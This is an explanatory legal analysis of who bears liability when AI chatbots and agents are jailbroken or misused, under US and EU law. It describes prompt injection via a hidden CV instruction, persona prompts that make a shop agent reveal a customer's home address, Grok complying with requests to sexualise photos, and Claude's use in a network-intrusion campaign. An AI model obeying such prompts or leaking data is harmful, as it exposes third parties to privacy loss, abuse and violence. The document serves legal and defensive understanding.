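OpenAI's terms may be hard to enforce against minors because in California, as in most American states, a person under 18 can generally cancel a contract. If Adam lacked the parental consent that OpenAI requires, the company can say that he should not have been using ChatGPT, but that also makes it harder to hold him to the other terms he accepted. The family also complains that OpenAI did not properly check users' ages, and an age rule does little to keep children out if the company doesn't enforce it.

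Terms of service are weakest against people who never agreed to them. The celebrities in the Storm-2139 images were not parties to Microsoft's customer contracts, and Adams did not accept ChatGPT's terms merely because her son used it. A provider can use its terms to recover money from the user who caused the harm, if that user can pay, but it can't use them to bar a third party's claim.

The Raines' lawsuit includes both a survival action and a wrongful death claim. In the survival action, they pursue the claim Adam could have brought if he had lived, so OpenAI can argue that he was bound by its terms. In the wrongful death claim, they seek compensation for their own loss, and it is harder to argue that their son waived their rights by accepting those terms. His conduct may still reduce what a jury awards them.

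In January 2026, xAI blamed users who had hardly needed to bypass any safeguards. People on X, the social network that xAI owns, had been asking Grok in plain words to sexualise photographs of women, and in some cases children, and Grok often complied. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and X's safety account both warned that anyone who got Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The users deserved the warning, since making some of these images is a crime with any tool. But OpenAI could at least say that Adam had got around its protections, whereas many of Grok's users had simply asked. Later that month, X announced technical limits on editing pictures of real people, which xAI could have imposed before it released the feature.

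## How European Union law divides the duties

European Union law defines each party's responsibilities more fully than American law does, though it spreads the rules over several statutes. The AI Act gives companies duties that public authorities enforce, but it does not give injured people a claim for compensation. The new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, the kind of information a business's chatbot is most likely to leak.

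| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for companies that make general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market after this date |
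| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The last two dates are new. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Steptoe points out that the regulation did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

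### Who counts as a provider or deployer

The AI Act defines "provider" and "deployer" more narrowly than everyday usage does, because it distinguishes a model from an AI system, the finished application. Under Article 3, a provider is anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name, even for free. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

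A furniture shop that buys a finished chatbot is therefore only a deployer. If the shop builds its own agent on a rented model, it is both the provider and the deployer of that agent, while the company that trained the model remains the model's provider. The shopper is neither a provider nor a deployer, and someone who types a DAN prompt at home for fun has no duties under the AI Act. Any responsibility he has comes from other laws or his contract with the company.

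The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. Under the Omnibus, it also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, and systems that are part of a very large online platform, such as Grok on X. A national authority would supervise the shop.

### Duties for the most capable models

*Article 55* of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These are models whose advanced capabilities could do serious harm across the EU, for instance to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider has four duties:

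1. Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers attack it as a hostile user would.
2. Assess and reduce the systemic risks.
3. Report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattacks.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

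Article 55 does not mention jailbreaks. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. CSET describes the Code as a voluntary tool. A provider may show compliance with the Act in other ways, and signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Companies that sign the Code promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code lists jailbreaking as an example. They have to test how well the safeguards work, consider whether anyone has already got past them, and allow a margin for the possibility that someone will. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until they have reduced the risk. A signatory therefore cannot assume, when assessing its model, that every user will obey the terms of use.

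The Code does not define "sufficiently robust" or set a maximum success rate for attacks. How strong the safeguards need to be depends on what the model could do without them. FAR.AI's tests show that Grok 4.5 is much easier to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but to find Grok's safeguards inadequate under the Code, the AI Office would also have to know how much a jailbroken Grok could help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon.

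Many jailbreaks are probably too minor to matter under the Code. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but a prompt that makes a chatbot swear or helps one fraudster write a letter is unlikely to count as one.

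The Code treats jailbreaks as a matter of "safety" and uses "security" for protecting the model against theft, leaks and unauthorised access. This resembles the distinction AI companies make in their bug bounties, but it doesn't excuse a provider from dealing with jailbreaks. Unlike the safety commitment, the security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than one anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

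#### Outside testers

Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. A company's disclosure procedure must not let it delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

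This is much more generous than the indefinite non-disclosure agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise. But it protects evaluators whom the company has accepted under published criteria. The Code also lists bug bounties as a way to monitor a model and to test the security of public-facing systems. It is unclear whether someone who joins a private bounty programme, or emails a jailbreak to a company unasked, gets the same protection.

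#### Incident reports

The deadline for a signatory's first report depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model contributed to the incident. The final report must analyse the causes, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A campaign like GTG-1002's, in which the group used Claude to break into company and government networks, would presumably fall under the five-day rule. Anthropic spent ten days tracing that campaign after detecting it, so it would have had to report before finishing its investigation. The European Commission's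 Code allows for this by letting companies leave gaps in the first report.

Finding a jailbreak in testing does not cause a serious incident, so these deadlines do not apply. The company has to update its risk report to the AI Office only if the discovery materially undermines its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. Anthropic and the US government would probably have disagreed about whether the Fable 5 jailbreak did so, since they disagreed about what it added.

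### The ban on sexual images

The AI Act deals with jailbreaks most directly in a ban that the Omnibus added after people used Grok to sexualise photographs of women and children. The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It applies from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

A provider breaks the ban if it supplies a system intended to make such images. It also breaks the ban if its system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. The provider has to take foreseeable misuse into account and correct misuse that it observes or that people report. According to the recitals, which explain the articles, this includes foreseeable ways around the safeguards. A persona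 prompt involves no technical modification, so a provider cannot ignore it just because it breaks the terms of use.

Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A provider with such safeguards that promptly blocks a new jailbreak when someone reports it would probably not break the ban.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to make the images, and getting around the safeguards does not excuse them. The provider and the deployer can therefore both break the law over the same image, and neither's guilt reduces the other's. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes private use, so the ban may not apply to a person who makes such images privately. That person may still be guilty of a crime under other laws, which the ban leaves in place.

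### High-risk systems

The AI Act's strictest general rules for AI systems apply to high-risk ones. Many of these help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, who gets a loan or how to grade an exam. Under Article 9, the provider must manage risks from normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under Article 15, the system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The article lists several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err.

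This fits some prompt injections well. A job applicant who hides an instruction in his CV telling a recruitment system to rank him first is an outsider changing its output. It fits an ordinary jailbreak less clearly, because a customer who types a persona prompt into his own account is authorised to use the system, though not to change its rules. Article 9 would still require the provider to consider this foreseeable misuse.

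Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, have a competent person oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider.

#### When a business becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a business takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. Suppose the furniture shop buys a customer-service chatbot and starts using it to decide who may buy a sofa on credit. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so the shop replaces the vendor as the provider of that particular system.

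In such cases, the Omnibus requires the vendor to give the new provider technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing. This could partly help deployers, who usually cannot tell how easily a model can be jailbroken. But a vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should change its product into a high-risk system, which gives vendors an obvious reason to say so in every contract.

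The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a business becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if it retrains the model using more than a third of the computing power used to train it originally. Writing a system prompt involves no training, so the shop does not take on the model company's duties by telling the model to be polite and discuss only furniture.

Businesses may also be unsure whether their system is high-risk. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported in July 2026 that the Commission's guidelines on this were still in draft.

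### Compensation for defective products

Each member state must write the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, into national law. A person who claims compensation under it must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The company cannot exclude this liability by contract.

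The EU's new product liability directive extends the definition of a product to software, according to the European Parliament's summary, while American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. A chart in Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) lists software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the law treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

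Whether the directive covers what a chatbot writes is still open to argument, because the recitals say that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product after a column mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A company might argue that a chatbot's dangerous advice is also only information. An injured user could reply that the software produced the advice and was supposed to prevent it. This argument matters less for an agent, which can cause harm through its actions.

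The directive covers only some kinds of damage to individuals: death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work; and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work. It does not cover an invasion of privacy by itself.

#### What makes software defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. A user who makes a sustained effort to get past a chatbot's safeguards may well have misused it unreasonably, which would weaken his own claim. The defendant would find it harder to rely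 on that misuse against a third party whom the product was supposed to protect from such users.

A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a claimant would need more than proof that a rival's model resists jailbreaks better. FAR.AI's comparison of models could still help show the level of safety that people can expect.

If a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, the court presumes that the product is defective. An injured person could therefore rely on a breach of the AI Act, even though the Act itself gives them no claim. This should be fairly simple for the rules on high-risk systems. It is unclear whether the duties in Article 55 also count, because they concern risks to society as a whole.

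#### Fault by the injured person and by others

For jailbreaks, it matters a great deal whether the injured person or a third party contributed to the damage. Under Article 13, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if a defective product and the injured person's own fault both contributed. If a third party contributed, the company still owes the injured person the full amount.

Suppose a defective AI agent causes €10,000 of damage, and a court considers a jailbreak 60% to blame. If the injured person typed the prompt, the court might award them €4,000 or nothing. If somebody else typed it, the injured person can claim the whole €10,000 from the company. The company may then try to recover part of it from the person who typed the prompt, but bears the loss if that person can't pay or nobody can find them.

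The recitals illustrate the rule with a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The article covers any act by a third party, so a claimant does not have to show that a jailbreak exploits such a vulnerability. The claimant must still show that the product was defective, which a successful jailbreak does not prove by itself.

### A leak from the furniture shop

Suppose in 2027 the furniture shop builds an agent on a rented model and gives it access to every customer's orders. A shopper asks the agent to play a warehouse manager who is exempt from privacy rules. The agent then gives him the home address of another customer, Anna.

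#### The shop

The AI Act covers little of this. The agent is not high-risk, so Article 15 does not apply. The shop has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system and support its staff in learning about AI, but neither duty would have kept Anna's address private.

The shop's main duties come from the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves unchanged. The shop is the "controller" of its customers' data because it decides why and how to use the data. It must protect the data with appropriate technical and organisational measures, and an agent that can open anyone's order for anyone who asks is very unlikely to meet that standard. The shop must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell Anna if the risk to her is high.

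Anna can claim compensation from the shop for financial loss and distress, and the shop cannot avoid paying just by blaming the shopper. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in 2023, after hackers published data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax authority. It held that a controller is not exempt merely because a third party caused the disclosure, and has to prove that it was in no way responsible. The court also held that a successful attack does not in itself show that the controller's security was inadequate, so a shop that had limited the agent to the logged-in customer's own orders would have a much better defence.

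#### The model's provider

The model's provider probably owes Anna nothing. One leaked address is not a systemic risk, and the provider did not choose what the agent could open. If the provider handles the data only on the shop's instructions, the GDPR treats it as a "processor", which is liable only if it breaks its own duties or departs from those instructions. But a processor must also keep data secure, and it is unsettled whether that includes making its model resistant to persona prompts. Anna would have a stronger case if the provider had advertised the model as safe for use with private records.

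#### The shopper

The shopper may have committed a crime. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally gets past a security measure to access a computer system without right, at least in cases that are not minor. National courts would have to decide whether talking an agent out of its instructions counts. If the agent had no real check on who could see an order, there may have been no security measure to get past. The shopper is in a worse position if he posts the address online, because the GDPR's exemption for personal activities does not cover making someone's data public.

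#### If someone gets hurt

The Product Liability Directive does not cover the leak alone, but it would cover Anna's injury if the shopper were her violent former partner and he went to her home and hurt her. The shop counts as the manufacturer because it developed the agent, even though only for its own use. If Anna proved that the agent was defective and that the leak helped cause the attack, the shop would owe her full compensation, even though her attacker is much more to blame.

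The company that made the model would be liable alongside the shop if a defect in the model made the agent defective. Anna could then claim the full amount from either. The company has a defence if the fault lay in the shop's design, which seems likely here because the shop let the agent open every order.

If the shop had bought the finished agent from a software vendor, the vendor would normally be the manufacturer. The shop would still be the controller of Anna's data and would have to answer to her for the leak.
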